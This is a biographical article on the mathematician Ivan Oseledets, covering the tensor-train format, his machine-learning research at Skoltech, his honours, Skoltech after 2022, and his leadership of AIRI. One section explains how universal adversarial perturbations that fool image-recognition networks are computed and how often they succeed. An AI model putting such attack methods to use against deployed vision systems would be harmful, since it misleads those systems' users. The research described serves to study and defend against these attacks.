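# Ivan Oseledets: from the tensor train to head of Russia's AIRI institute

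## Training in Moscow and the tensor train, 2000–2013

Ivan Valeryevich Oseledets (born in Moscow in 1983) is a Russian mathematician who works on numerical algorithms and machine learning. He is best known for the tensor train, a compact way to store and compute with arrays of many dimensions. He later became a professor at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), a research university in Moscow. He now heads the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI), a Moscow non-profit, and the AI faculty of Moscow State University.

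Oseledets, whose father Valery proved the Oseledets theorem on dynamical systems, took his first degree at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 2006. He did his research under the matrix specialist Evgeny Tyrtyshnikov at the Marchuk Institute of Numerical Mathematics of the Russian Academy of Sciences (INM RAS). Numerical mathematics is the study of algorithms that compute approximate answers to mathematical problems, including how large their errors are and how much computation they need. Oseledets became a Candidate of Sciences, comparable to a PhD, in 2007, and a Doctor of Sciences, a higher Russian degree that requires a further dissertation, in 2012. His profile on the Russian mathematics portal Math-Net.Ru, *Oseledets, Ivan Valer'evich*, lists the doctorate under computing mathematics and includes papers from 2005.

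Tyrtyshnikov's group had worked for years on approximating large matrices. Oseledets presented the tensor train in his 2010 lecture slides, *Tensor trains, TT and QTT formats*, as the result of an attempt to extend that work from two dimensions to many.

### The problem of many indices

In this field, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A matrix is a tensor with two. Sampling a function of ten variables at ten points per variable produces an array with ten indices and 10¹⁰ entries, about 80 gigabytes in ordinary double precision. An eleventh variable makes it ten times larger. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. In *Matrices, Tensors, Computations*, Tyrtyshnikov gave the example of an array with 300 indices of two values each, which has 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the universe. Nobody can compute with such an array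 unless it has some structure to exploit.

For matrices, the usual structure is low rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of products of a column and a row that add up to it. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 has a million entries, but five columns and five rows, 10,000 numbers in all, determine it. Most matrices in practice do not have exactly low rank, but many are close to one that does. Low-rank approximation replaces such a matrix with a product of much smaller ones.

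The standard tool for finding such a replacement is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It factorises any matrix as A = U S Vᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are mutually perpendicular unit vectors and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values, in decreasing order. Keep the r largest singular values, drop the others, and the result is the closest matrix of rank r. The error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the dropped values. (Distance here means the Frobenius norm, written ‖A‖: the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries.)

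This does not extend easily to arrays with three or more indices. The most direct generalisation, the canonical decomposition, writes an array with d indices as a sum of r terms, each a product of d factors, one for each index. If every index takes n values, this requires only dnr numbers. But as Oseledets explained in *Tensor-Train Decomposition* (2011), which became the standard reference for his format, finding the smallest possible r is NP-hard, a best approximation of given rank may not exist, and the available algorithms can get stuck even when a good approximation exists. The older Tucker format is stable and based on the SVD, but it contains a core array with rᵈ entries, which is 9,765,625 for ten indices and r = 5.

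In 2009 two groups found a way around both difficulties. Sergey Dolgov, then a younger member of the Moscow group, recounted in *TT-GMRES* that Wolfgang Hackbusch and Stefan Kühn, followed by Lars Grasedyck, proposed one hierarchical scheme, while Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov independently proposed a slightly different one. These schemes split the indices into two groups, then split each group repeatedly, forming a tree, and stored only small three-index arrays. They worked but needed recursive programs. Oseledets then noticed that he could write the same parameters in a line, so the decomposition did not need a tree, as he stated in his 2010 slides.

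### The format and two examples

A tensor train (TT) writes each entry of the array as a product of matrices, one for each index:

A(i1, i2, …, id) = G1(i1) G2(i2) … Gd(id)

Each value of the index ik has a matrix Gk(ik) with r(k−1) rows and r(k) columns, where the sizes r(k) are called TT ranks. The first and last ranks equal 1, so the first factor is a row, the last is a column, and the product is a single number. The matrices for all values of one index form a three-index array called a core. In a diagram, the cores look like train carriages coupled by the shared summation indices, and Oseledets took the name "tensor train" from that picture.

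If the array with ten indices of ten values has TT ranks all equal to 5, the first core consists of ten rows of length 5, or 50 numbers. Each of the eight middle cores consists of ten 5 × 5 matrices, or 250 numbers, and the last core again has 50. The format therefore stores 50 + 8·250 + 50 = 2,100 numbers instead of ten billion. Looking up an entry means picking one matrix from each core and multiplying them from left to right, which takes about 200 multiplications. For d indices of n values and ranks equal to r, the format stores (d − 2)nr² + 2nr numbers, so storage grows linearly with the number of indices. Whether the format is practical depends almost entirely on r.

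Some arrays have small TT ranks exactly. The simplest instructive case is the sum A(i1, …, id) = i1 + … + id, for which Oseledets wrote out the factors in his slides. For three indices they are:

```
( i1  1 )  ·  ( 1    0 )  ·  ( 1  )
              ( i2   1 )     ( i3 )
```

Multiplying the row by the square matrix gives the row (i1 + i2, 1). Multiplying that by the column gives the required sum, (i1 + i2)·1 + 1·i3 = i1 + i2 + i3. Each additional index requires another copy of the square matrix. The left entry of the row holds the running total, and the 1 beside it allows the next index to be added. For d indices, all TT ranks are still 2, whereas the canonical rank of the same array is d. The function sin(x1 + … + xd) also has TT ranks of 2. Its middle factors are rotation matrices, and the formula repeatedly applies the school rule for the sine of a sum.

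### Computing a tensor train

Oseledets showed that the smallest possible r(k) is the ordinary matrix rank of an "unfolding" of the tensor, in which the first k indices number the rows and the remaining indices number the columns. In the sum example, every entry of an unfolding is a row total plus a column total, so the rank is 2.

The proof doubles as an algorithm, TT-SVD. For the ten-index array it runs as follows:

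1. Choose a relative accuracy ε and set the tolerance δ = ε‖A‖/√(d − 1). With d = 10 this is ε‖A‖/3.
2. Reshape the array into a matrix with 10 rows, for i1, and 10⁹ columns, for all the other indices.
3. Compute its SVD and drop the smallest singular values, as many as possible while the error stays below δ. The number that remain is r(1). The matrix U, with 10 rows and r(1) columns, is the first core.
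4. Take what is left, S Vᵀ, and reshape it so that the rows carry r(1) together with i2. It now has 10·r(1) rows and 10⁸ columns.
5. Compute the SVD again, truncate, cut off the second core, and repeat. After nine SVDs the remainder is the last core.

If the truncation at cut k has error ε(k), the total error is at most √(ε(1)² + … + ε(d−1)²). The squared errors add up because the part each SVD discards is perpendicular to the part it keeps. With the tolerance δ at every step, the final error is therefore at most ε‖A‖. Oseledets also proved that a best approximation with given TT ranks always exists, which is not guaranteed in the canonical format, and that the error of TT-SVD is at most √(d − 1) times the error of that best approximation, or three times for a tensor with ten indices.

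Addition, elementwise multiplication and the product of a matrix and a vector all work directly on the cores, without unpacking the array, but they increase the ranks. Adding two tensor trains adds their ranks, and multiplying them multiplies the ranks. It is therefore important to reduce the ranks afterwards, which Oseledets calls rounding, by analogy with rounding a decimal number. One pass through the train from right to left makes the cores orthogonal, and a second pass from left to right truncates them using small SVDs. This takes on the order of dnr³ operations. For instance, adding an array to itself doubles every rank, and rounding restores the original ranks.

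His main test in the 2011 paper was an eigenvalue problem in 19 variables, a simplified model of interacting particles. With 64 grid points per variable, the unknown vector has 64¹⁹ components, roughly 2 × 10³⁴. In TT form its ranks never exceeded 4, so it could be stored with fewer than 18,000 numbers, and one step of the iteration, including rounding, took 0.06 seconds. The problem tested the arithmetic more than the physics. Oseledets said his method was surely not the best one, and he left open how to verify that the computed eigenvalue was the smallest.

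### Reading only selected entries

TT-SVD starts from the full array. The computation it requires therefore grows exponentially with the number of indices, and it is practical only when the array fits in memory, according to *TT-SVD Algorithm*, an online guide to tensor networks. The tensor train format is needed for arrays that are too large to fit.

The solution was cross, or skeleton, approximation, a technique that Tyrtyshnikov and his colleague Sergei Goreinov had long worked on for matrices. A matrix of rank r is determined by r of its columns and r of its rows, as long as the square block where they cross is invertible. A multiplication table, for example, has rank 1, so any entry can be computed from the first row and first column as A(i, j) = A(i, 1)·A(1, j)/A(1, 1). For higher ranks, the matrix is the product of the chosen columns, the inverse of the crossing block and the chosen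 rows. When the matrix has low rank only approximately, accuracy depends heavily on which rows and columns are chosen, and a good rule is to look for the crossing block whose determinant is largest in absolute value. Oseledets, Savostianov and Tyrtyshnikov first extended the technique to arrays with three indices in *Tucker Dimensionality Reduction of Three-Dimensional Arrays in Linear Time*.

Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov extended it to any number of indices in *TT-cross approximation for multidimensional arrays* (2010). In their formula, each core consists of entries taken from the array. One index runs through all its values while the indices to its left and right stay fixed at a few selected combinations. The inverse of a small crossing block sits between each pair of neighbouring cores. If the TT ranks are at most r, on the order of dnr² entries are enough to recover the array exactly.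 For the ten-index example with ranks of 5, that means around 2,500 entries out of ten billion. The user supplies a procedure that returns any entry. The algorithm sweeps back and forth along the train and improves the selected combinations with maxvol, a routine that searches for submatrices with large determinants.

One application was integration in many variables. Approximating an integral on a grid means summing the function's weighted values over all nᵈ points. If the function is in TT form, one can instead sum the weighted matrices within each core separately and then multiply the d results. Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov computed integrals with between 100 and 4,000 variables this way.

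The tensor-train format is also useful for data with a single index. A vector of length 2ᵈ can be reshaped into an array with d indices of two values each, which amounts to writing each position in binary, and a tensor train can then compress the array. This variant is called the quantised or "quantics" tensor train (QTT). In his 2010 slides, Oseledets deliberately used a crude method, adding up rectangles, to compute the integral of sin x / x from zero to infinity, which equals π/2. The computation needed 2⁷⁷ grid points, but the ranks were only 12 and it ran in one second.

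The cross method has weaker guarantees than TT-SVD. Its recovery formula is exact when the array has an exact low-rank form, but the user must still find a good set of entries. For arrays that are only approximately of low rank, theory lagged behind practice for years. Osinskii, in *Tensor trains approximation estimates in the Chebyshev norm*, later proved the first error bound that, at a fixed rank, grows only polynomially with the number of indices. Oseledets and Khamadeev, in *Scientists made tensor train decomposition faster and more accurate*, acknowledge that methods which treat the array as a black box can converge poorly even when an exact tensor train exists. They describe an alternative that Gleb Ryzhakov and Oseledets presented in 2023, which builds the cores directly from a formula for the entries when one is available.

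### Where the format fails

No format can compress every array, and the tensor train cannot compress an array of random numbers. With ten indices of ten values each, the array's unfolding at the middle cut is a 100,000 × 100,000 matrix of full rank, and the fifth core alone has 10⁴ × 10 × 10⁵ = 10¹⁰ entries, as many as the original array. Some arrays fall between this extreme and the sum example, with ranks that grow slowly. Oseledets examined operators in which every pair of variables interacts, which arise in pricing options on several assets. For 19 variables, the largest TT rank was 11, compared with a canonical rank of 171, and an anonymous referee provided the proof that the TT rank grows at most linearly with the number of variables.

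The order of the indices also matters, since the train only cuts the list into a left and a right part. For example, an array with four indices of ten values each might equal 1 when i1 = i3 and i2 = i4, and 0 otherwise. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the middle cut separates both matching pairs, so the rank there is 100 and the cores hold 20,200 numbers, about twice the array's 10,000 entries. The order 1, 3, 2, 4 keeps each pair on one side of the middle cut, so the rank there falls to 1 and the cores hold 400 numbers.

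Oseledets was confident that a suitable order could nearly always be found. In the same 2010 lecture, he offered ten euros to anyone who sent him an array that fitted on his laptop and had small ranks in some tree format, if he could not return a reordering with equally small TT ranks within two days. Choosing the order has remained a research topic, and the bibliography of *Algebraic Operations on Tensor Trains* (2026) includes a paper devoted entirely to optimising it.

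### Priority and collaborators

Physicists were already using the same formula, which they call the matrix product state, to describe a chain of quantum particles with one matrix for each particle. The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which Steven White introduced in 1992 for quantum spin systems, optimises such states a few matrices at a time and also limits the ranks by discarding the least important components. Oseledets identified the matrix product state as the same format in his 2011 paper, and in his slides he credited physicists with the method that he and Boris Khoromskij then used to compute molecular vibrations. With Dmitry Savostyanov, he wrote a version of the cross method that adjusts its own ranks, which he described in *Fast adaptive interpolation of multidimensional arrays in TT-format* (2012) as based on the DMRG scheme.

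In the conclusion of the 2011 paper, Oseledets also calls the tensor train, in some sense, another way of writing the tree formats, with the same small arrays and the same complexity estimates. He and Tyrtyshnikov added a general numerical toolkit that works on any array, whether or not it describes a quantum system, lets the user set an error bound in advance, and builds the train from sampled entries. The compact form was also far easier to program, taking about 150 lines of MATLAB where the recursive version had taken several thousand lines of C and Fortran. Oseledets released the code as the TT-Toolbox, so other researchers could try the method without programming it themselves. It was already online when he gave the talk *TT-Decomposition of Tensors with Application to High-Dimensional Problems and Data Compression* in 2010. *An Implicit, Moment-Conserving Low-Rank Tensor Method for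 the Hybrid Kinetic-Ion Fluid-Electron Plasma* (2026) credits him with a format that avoids the need for a tree without taking more memory, although a naive implementation does take slightly more.

Credit is also shared within Moscow, where a Skoltech course on numerical linear algebra attributes the decomposition to "Oseledets, Tyrtyshnikov 2009 and Oseledets, 2011". The dates differ partly because of a publishing delay. Oseledets submitted the later paper in March 2009, and in *Tensor-Train decomposition paper finally published!* (2011) he wrote that the review had taken more than two years. By the time the paper appeared, he and others had published results that relied on it.

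His publication list to 2011, *Список публикаций Оселедца И.В*, shows that much of his work was joint, most often with Tyrtyshnikov. Savostyanov appears from 2005, and Goreinov and Nikolai Zamarashkin, also of the Moscow institute, worked with him on choosing good submatrices and on inverting structured matrices. From 2009 the work had a second base at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig, where Khoromskij worked with him on differential equations in many dimensions. Dolgov joined them in 2010. Tyrtyshnikov (2012), in *Numerical Methods with Tensor Representations of Data*, lists Hackbusch and Grasedyck, who had developed the rival tree format, among the Leipzig collaborators.

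### The SIAM prize and a recent use

Oseledets, Christian Lubich and Bart Vandereycken won an Outstanding Paper Prize from the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) for "Time Integration of Tensor Trains", published in the *SIAM Journal on Numerical Analysis* in 2015. The paper deals with following a tensor train as it changes over time, for example as the solution of an evolving quantum system, while its ranks stay fixed. The researchers received the award, one of three that SIAM gives each year, at the society's annual meeting in July 2018, according to Skoltech's *Ivan Oseledets receives the SIAM Outstanding Paper Prize* (2018). Only papers from 2014 to 2016 were eligible that year, so Oseledets's best-known work, the 2011 tensor-train paper, was too old to be considered.

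Oseledets and his colleagues still use the format on problems of the kind he started with. *Global Optimization of Atomic Clusters via Physically-Constrained Tensor Train Decomposition* (Sozykin, Rybin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a standard task in computational chemistry, finding the lowest-energy arrangement of a group of atoms. Each atom has three coordinates, so the energy of a cluster of only 20 atoms is a function of 60 variables, and a table of its values on even a coarse grid would be far too large for any computer's memory. Oseledets is one of eight authors, most of them at Skoltech. The others include Ryzhakov, his co-author on the 2023 method, and Andrei Chertkov, who like Oseledets also works at AIRI.

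## Skoltech: from tensors to machine learning, 2013 onward

Oseledets joined Skoltech in 2013, a year after his Doctor of Sciences degree, and was applying tensor methods to neural networks by the end of 2014. According to RQC's *Ivan Oseledets*, a speaker biography from a 2023 conference, he became an associate professor in 2013, a full professor in 2019 and director of the Center for Artificial Intelligence Technology in 2021. His promotion to full professor may have come slightly later, since Skoltech (2020) still called him an associate professor in April 2020, when he led its Scientific Computing Group. Skoltech's goals for the centre included making AI systems robust and interpretable and finding out how they can learn from small amounts of data.

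He no longer directs the centre, although some biographies, such as the one in DAMDID's *Invited Talks*, still call him its director. His staff page, Skoltech's *Ivan Oseledets*, lists him as a full professor and head of the Laboratory of Computational Intelligence in the university's AI Center. Evgeny Burnaev directs the AI Center, according to the July 2026 membership list of Skoltech's Academic Council. The change came after June 2022, when Kukava (2022) interviewed Oseledets as director in *Ivan Oseledets, Director of the Skoltech AI Technology Centre*.

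### Compressing a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which combines numbers using weights set during training. In 2014 the best systems for recognising images were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer takes a stack of images, called channels, slides a small window across them and computes weighted sums of the values inside it. The weights form a tensor with four indices, one each for the row within the window, the column within the window, the input channel and the output channel.

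In *Speeding-up Convolutional Neural Networks Using Fine-tuned CP-Decomposition* (2014), Lebedev, Ganin and colleagues, including Oseledets and the computer-vision researcher Victor Lempitsky, replaced this tensor with a low-rank approximation. They used the older canonical decomposition instead of the tensor train. A decomposition with R terms turns one slow layer into four fast ones in sequence. The first mixes the input channels into R new channels, the second and third slide one-dimensional windows over these vertically and horizontally, and the fourth mixes the R channels into the outputs.

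For a window of d × d pixels, S input channels and T output channels, the number of weights falls from STd² to R(S + 2d + T). One layer in their tests had 48 input channels, 128 output channels and a 9 × 9 window, so it had 497,664 weights. With R = 64, the four replacement layers have 12,416 in total.

Because the canonical rank is hard to find, the group fixed R before fitting the factors by least squares, and tried several values of R. They then fine-tuned the whole network, training it further on its original task so that the other layers could adapt to the approximation. The approximation did not need to be close, and in one layer an error of 78% left the network's accuracy unchanged.

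The group tested its method mainly on a small network that sorts 24 × 24 pixel images into 36 classes of digits and letters. With two layers compressed, the network ran 8.5 times faster on an ordinary processor, and its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.2%. An earlier method had made it 4.2 times faster with the same drop in accuracy. AlexNet, a much larger network, needed higher ranks. The group compressed only its second layer, which ran 4.5 times faster with a rank of 140, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

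*Tensorizing Neural Networks* (2015) applied the tensor train itself to another type of layer, but the approach has worked less well on large language models. In *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026), Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues found that tensor formats, including the tensor train, did no better than matrix methods at equal compression. This is partly because these decompositions minimise the total squared error over all weights, whereas a language model can depend heavily on a few weights that contribute almost nothing to that total.

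### One perturbation for many images

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that a person barely notices but that can make an image-recognition network assign the image to the wrong class. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had shown that a single "universal" perturbation could work on most images. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Khrulkov and Oseledets found a way to compute one with linear algebra.

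A small perturbation ε changes a layer's output by approximately Jε, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output responds to each pixel. An attacker therefore wants the ε that J magnifies most. If ε and Jε are both measured by ordinary length, this is the first singular vector of J, which the SVD provides. Khrulkov and Oseledets instead measured ε by its largest change to any pixel, since that largely determines whether a person notices it, and used a different measure for the output. The solution is then a generalised singular vector. To find one perturbation for many images, they stacked the Jacobians of 64 images into one tall matrix and solved the same problem for that matrix.

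Storing such a matrix for a standard network would take roughly 30 terabytes. They avoided storing it by using a version of the power method, which starts from a trial vector, repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and its transpose, and rescales it each time. Ordinary deep-learning software can compute these products without forming the matrix.

They tested the perturbations on 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, changing no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best perturbation changed the predicted class of 60% of the images for a network called VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50. One computed from only 16 images changed VGG-19's prediction 56% of the time, while the earlier method had needed about 3,000 images for similar rates. Perturbations computed for one network also worked on others, sometimes better than those networks' own perturbations. Many looked like patterns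 of edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that they disrupt the edge detection that most image networks learn.

The theory did not fully predict the results, because a layer with a larger singular value did not necessarily give a more effective perturbation than other layers in the same network. They also proposed penalising large Jacobians during training as a defence, but left this for later work.

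Other researchers have since extended universal perturbations to object detection and image segmentation, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Oseledets, Kseniia Kuvshinova and Olga Tsymboi developed the singular-vector method further in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024).

### Searching with the tensor train

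The third paper returned to his own format, the tensor train. *TTOpt* (Sozykin, Chertkov and colleagues, 2022), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used it to find the largest or smallest value of a function without using the function's derivatives. The method treated the function's values on a grid as a tensor too large to compute in full, then searched it with the cross method.

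The submatrices that the maxvol routine selects for their large determinants also tend to contain large entries. If an R × R submatrix has the largest possible determinant in absolute value, its largest entry is at least 1/R² of the largest entry in the whole matrix, again in absolute value. With R = 4 that guarantees only a sixteenth, but in the group's experiments the submatrix usually came much closer. For a function of two variables, TTOpt works as follows:

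1. Pick R columns of the grid at random and compute the function at every point in them.
2. Use maxvol to select R rows from those columns.
3. Compute the function along the selected rows, and use maxvol to select R new columns.
4. Repeat, keeping the best value found so far.

With more variables, the algorithm sweeps back and forth along the train and makes the same selection at each index. To search for a minimum, it first transforms the function so that the smallest values become the largest. It also splits each variable into binary digits, as in the quantised tensor train, so ten variables with 2²⁵ grid points each become 250 indices with two possible values each.

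The bound on the largest entry is known only for matrices. For functions of more than two variables, the search may miss the optimum, and the only guarantee is that its best value never gets worse.

The group tested TTOpt on ten standard functions of ten variables, allowing 100,000 evaluations for each. On seven of the functions, TTOpt had the smallest error of the seven derivative-free methods compared. A genetic algorithm did better on two and the evolution strategy CMA-ES on one. The comparison probably favors TTOpt somewhat, because the group ran the competing methods with default settings, and CMA-ES diverged on several functions. On one function, TTOpt's error stayed at 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ as the number of variables rose from 10 to 500, although the 500-variable case took about 56 minutes.

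The second set of tests was in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. The agents were small neural networks controlling simulated bodies and vehicles, and TTOpt searched directly for the weights that gave the highest total reward. When each weight could take only three values, TTOpt beat three evolutionary methods on all four tasks. On HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged figure learns to run, it scored 4,211 on average, compared with 2,550 for the next best method. With 256 possible values per weight, it came first on only two tasks, second on HalfCheetah and third on the other. The method therefore seems best suited to coarse, discrete choices.

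TTOpt has since become a module in a scientific software package, described in *ODAT-SE* (2026), and Oseledets's group has developed a successor, PROTES. PROTES stores a probability distribution over possible solutions as a tensor train, draws candidates from it and adjusts it towards the best ones, as *Higher-Order vs. Quadratic Binary Optimization* (2026) explains. In *Constraint-Aware Discrete Black-Box Optimization Using Tensor Decomposition* (2026), PROTES came first among four existing methods on only one of five test problems.

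### Collaborators

ML Anthology's *Oseledets, Ivan* lists 37 of his machine-learning papers from 2018 to 2026, and only six of their titles mention tensors. Khrulkov co-wrote ten of the 37, more than anyone else. The longer list in dblp's *Ivan V. Oseledets* includes his work in applied fields such as satellite imaging. The main collaborations in the two lists, together with the 2014 paper, are:

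| Collaborators | Work with Oseledets |
|---|---|
| Victor Lempitsky | Compressing convolutional networks; representing images in hyperbolic space |
| Maksim Rakhuba | Compressing convolutional networks; optimisation over tensor trains |
| Valentin Khrulkov | Universal perturbations; theory of recurrent networks; image-generating networks |
| Andrzej Cichocki, Anh-Huy Phan | Tensor decompositions, including later network compression and TTOpt |
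| Andrei Chertkov, Gleb Ryzhakov | Approximating and optimising functions with tensor trains |
| Julia Gusak, Talgat Daulbaev, Alexandr Katrutsa | Neural networks defined by differential equations |
| Vladimir Fanaskov, Alexander Rudikov, Ekaterina Muravleva | Neural networks that help solve partial differential equations |
| Mikhail Pautov, Nurislam Tursynbek, Aleksandr Petiushko | Certifying that small changes to an input will not alter a network's answer |
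| Evgeny Frolov | Recommender systems |
| Svetlana Illarionova, Dmitrii Shadrin | Analysing satellite images, especially of forests |

### Honours and the Presidential Council

Most of his honours recognise the tensor work or his career as a whole. In February 2019 Vladimir Putin presented him with the Russian President's prize for young scientists for 2018. The prize was for a computational technology, based on tensor decompositions, for multidimensional problems in physics, chemistry, biology and data analysis. In 2019 he also received the Ilya Segalovich award, which the technology company Yandex gives for work in computer science and which is named after one of its co-founders. RQC lists that award without a more specific reason.

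Oseledets received the Humboldt Research Award, which Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation gives for a researcher's entire academic record, along with an invitation to work with colleagues in Germany. RQC dates the award to 2020, although the award period began in February 2022. In April 2022 the Russian Academy of Sciences gave him the title Professor of the Academy, which is honorary and does not make him a member. He received a Moscow government award for young scientists in 2023.

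In a decree of 14 April 2020, Putin also appointed him to the Presidential Council for Science and Education, which the president chairs. Skoltech reported that Oseledets called the seat "a great privilege". It is unclear whether he still holds it. A later Startup Village biography, *Ivan Oseledets*, covers his prizes and editorial posts but does not mention the Council.

### Skoltech after February 2022

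The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had helped found Skoltech in 2011. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, MIT announced that it was ending the partnership. T-invariant, an outlet that covers Russian science, reports in its investigation *From Boutique Research Institute to Science Strike Force* (2026) that the United States, New Zealand and Ukraine then imposed sanctions on Skoltech, and that Australia, Switzerland and Japan followed a year later. The US announcement referred to defence contracts. Alexander Kuleshov, Skoltech's president at the time, denied that there were any.

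In Skoltech's *Annual Report 2022*, Kuleshov also listed cancelled research projects, resignations from the board and departures among the academic leadership. Even routine payments and purchases had become difficult. The Russian Science Foundation's joint programmes with Germany, France and Belgium ended the same year.

This was a poor time to start a research stay in Germany. Skoltech had reported that Oseledets planned to use his Humboldt award to work with the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Mathematics (ITWM) on modelling physical processes with machine learning. There is no public record of whether he did. dblp lists papers he wrote between 2021 and 2024 with Oleg Iliev, a mathematician who has worked at ITWM, several of them on flow through porous materials. But they began collaborating before the award period, and the list does not show whether the award supported any of their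 work.

T-invariant traced the careers of 358 researchers who worked at Skoltech in 2020–2021. By 2026 only 141 still had a Skoltech affiliation, while 121 had moved to institutions abroad and 63 to other organisations in Russia. Some would have left anyway, since the count includes postdocs and junior researchers, who usually change jobs within a few years. Of the 51 foreign researchers, 37 left Russia, compared with 84 of the 307 Russians. The university's total headcount initially rose, from 1,230 to 1,293 during 2022.

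Skoltech's foreign partners changed too. It had 54 international agreements in 2021 and 31 in April 2026. Of those 31, 17 were with Chinese universities and none were with Western institutions. That month Skoltech (2026) announced a new president, the chemist Yulia Gorbunova, and a new board chairman, Igor Shuvalov, who heads the state development corporation VEB.RF. Skoltech's strategy to 2030 prioritises "technological sovereignty" and includes a large programme of AI for engineering and industry.

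## Leading AIRI and a new faculty at Moscow State University

Oseledets runs AIRI, where he had already led a research group, and is dean of the AI faculty that Moscow State University opened in 2025. He still has a laboratory at Skoltech, but his main job is no longer there.

### An institute close to Sber

AIRI is an autonomous non-profit organisation, a Russian legal form for bodies that provide services such as research or teaching and have no shareholders. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and organisations, gives AIRI's state registration number as 1207700493978. The number's second and third digits stand for the year, so AIRI registered in 2020. In its Russian-language *Годовой отчёт* (annual report) for 2022, the institute calls 2022 its second year, so it counts from 2021.

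It is unclear how much of AIRI's money comes from Sber, Russia's largest bank, but the two work together. In *Sberbank Summarized the Company’s Research Activities in 2025* (2026), Sber calls AIRI its "research partner" and counts the two organisations' papers together. Sber also supports Optimal Cognitive Core, an AIRI project on small language models. According to CNews' *AIRI представил экономичную текстовую модель для агентных задач* (2026), the project has produced synthetic training data for GigaChat 4 Ultra, one of the bank's large models.

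The clearest example of AIRI's research ending up in a Sber product is in medicine. According to its *Annual report* for 2024, AIRI chose a medical project as its main result of the year. Its researchers worked with the company SberMedAI to build an assistant for the app of SberHealth, Sber's medical company. The assistant, which runs on GigaChat, suggests a preliminary diagnosis, refers the user to a specialist and explains test results. The laboratory that built the assistant also developed Moonshot, a model that drafts the findings and conclusion of a chest X-ray report. An early version of Moonshot came second in one international competition and fifth in another.

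In an October 2026 interview with *Vedomosti*, *Иван Оселедец: Наука должна оставаться международной*, Oseledets described how AIRI collected data for a medical system. Doctors worked in pairs, one playing the doctor and the other a patient with a given diagnosis. Their conversations yielded about 2,000 chains of reasoning. The researchers used these to build a system with six stages and 16 agents, AI programs that each handle part of the task. SberHealth was already using it in 2025. Oseledets favors this approach because, he argues, developers of industrial AI need more than an archive of data. They also need to know how a specialist makes decisions, deals with constraints and corrects mistakes.

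AIRI has since taken this approach beyond medicine. In July 2026 it opened a laboratory for industrial AI with Sberbank and Ural Federal University, CNews reported in *AIRI, Сбербанк и УрФУ открыли лабораторию ИИ в промышленности* (2026). Two weeks later it agreed to set up another with Novosibirsk State University, according to *НГУ и AIRI создадут совместную учебно-научную лабораторию индустриального искусственного интеллекта* (2026). AIRI is also developing its consulting arm with GigaAcademy. Oseledets told *Vedomosti* that companies expect a finished product while scientists usually have a prototype, and that someone has to do the work in between.

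### His appointment and the institute's growth

Oseledets became CEO of AIRI in 2023 or, at the latest, early in 2024, but the exact date is uncertain. Maxim Eremenko signed AIRI's report for 2022 as general director, and Oseledets appears in it only as head of the Computational Intelligence group. Oseledets signed the *Annual report* for 2023 as CEO. OpenSanctions lists Leonid Zhukov as a general director but gives no dates, so he may have served before Eremenko or briefly after.

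AIRI doubled in size during 2024, to more than 200 staff. Its report for that year lists 31 research group leaders, up from 15 two years earlier. Oseledets is one of them, since he kept his group when he became CEO. AIRI's counts of its publications are below. A* and A are the two highest grades in a widely used ranking of computer science conferences, and Q1 journals are those in the top quarter of their field.

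| Year | All publications | A* conferences | A conferences | Q1 journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 101 | 21 | 9 | 25 |
| 2023 | 146 | 30 | 8 | 43 |
| 2024, Russian edition | 221 | 65 | 25 | 56 |
| 2024, English edition | 236 | 66 | 25 | 59 |

In the English edition of AIRI's 2024 report, the breakdown by conference adds up to 66 A* papers, one more than in the Russian edition. Oseledets's foreword gives the same total in both editions, 90 papers at A and A* conferences, which matches the Russian figures. Perhaps AIRI prepared the translation later and had found more papers by then. By either count, its A* papers roughly tripled in two years. Seventeen of the 2024 A* papers were at NeurIPS.

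These figures overstate what AIRI produced alone, because many of its researchers also work at universities, and a paper can count toward the total of every institution that employs one of its authors. For instance, Evgeny Burnaev of Skoltech also leads an AIRI group, and AIRI's 2022 report describes much of that group's work as joint with Skoltech.

Sber and AIRI together published 440 papers in 2025, nearly half of them in leading international journals and conference proceedings, according to Sber's summary. The summary does not give AIRI's share, so the total is not comparable with the figures in the table.

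### "Applied AGI"

In his foreword to the 2023 report, Oseledets set AIRI the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to do most intellectual work. This AGI would combine several types of data, such as text and images, and consist of several cooperating agents. He wrote that Skoltech, the Higher School of Economics and other Russian institutions also worked on AI, but that only AIRI had strong AI as its primary goal. He believed AIRI could succeed.

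A year later the institute had a narrower formula, "applied AGI". The 2024 report does not define this as a level of ability that a system must reach. It defines it through conditions that research should meet, under two headings:

- **Scientific validity.** The researchers publish their results at A or A* conferences or in Q1 journals.
- **Business benefit.** A particular customer wants the research and has estimated its effect on the business beforehand. The ideas then go into a product or a trial at a company.

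The research falls into five areas. Three concern a system's ability to handle several types of data, to plan and act as an agent, and to control a physical body such as a robot. The fourth is the world model, which covers knowledge, forecasting, and cause and effect. The fifth, computing and data, includes cheaper training and synthetic data.

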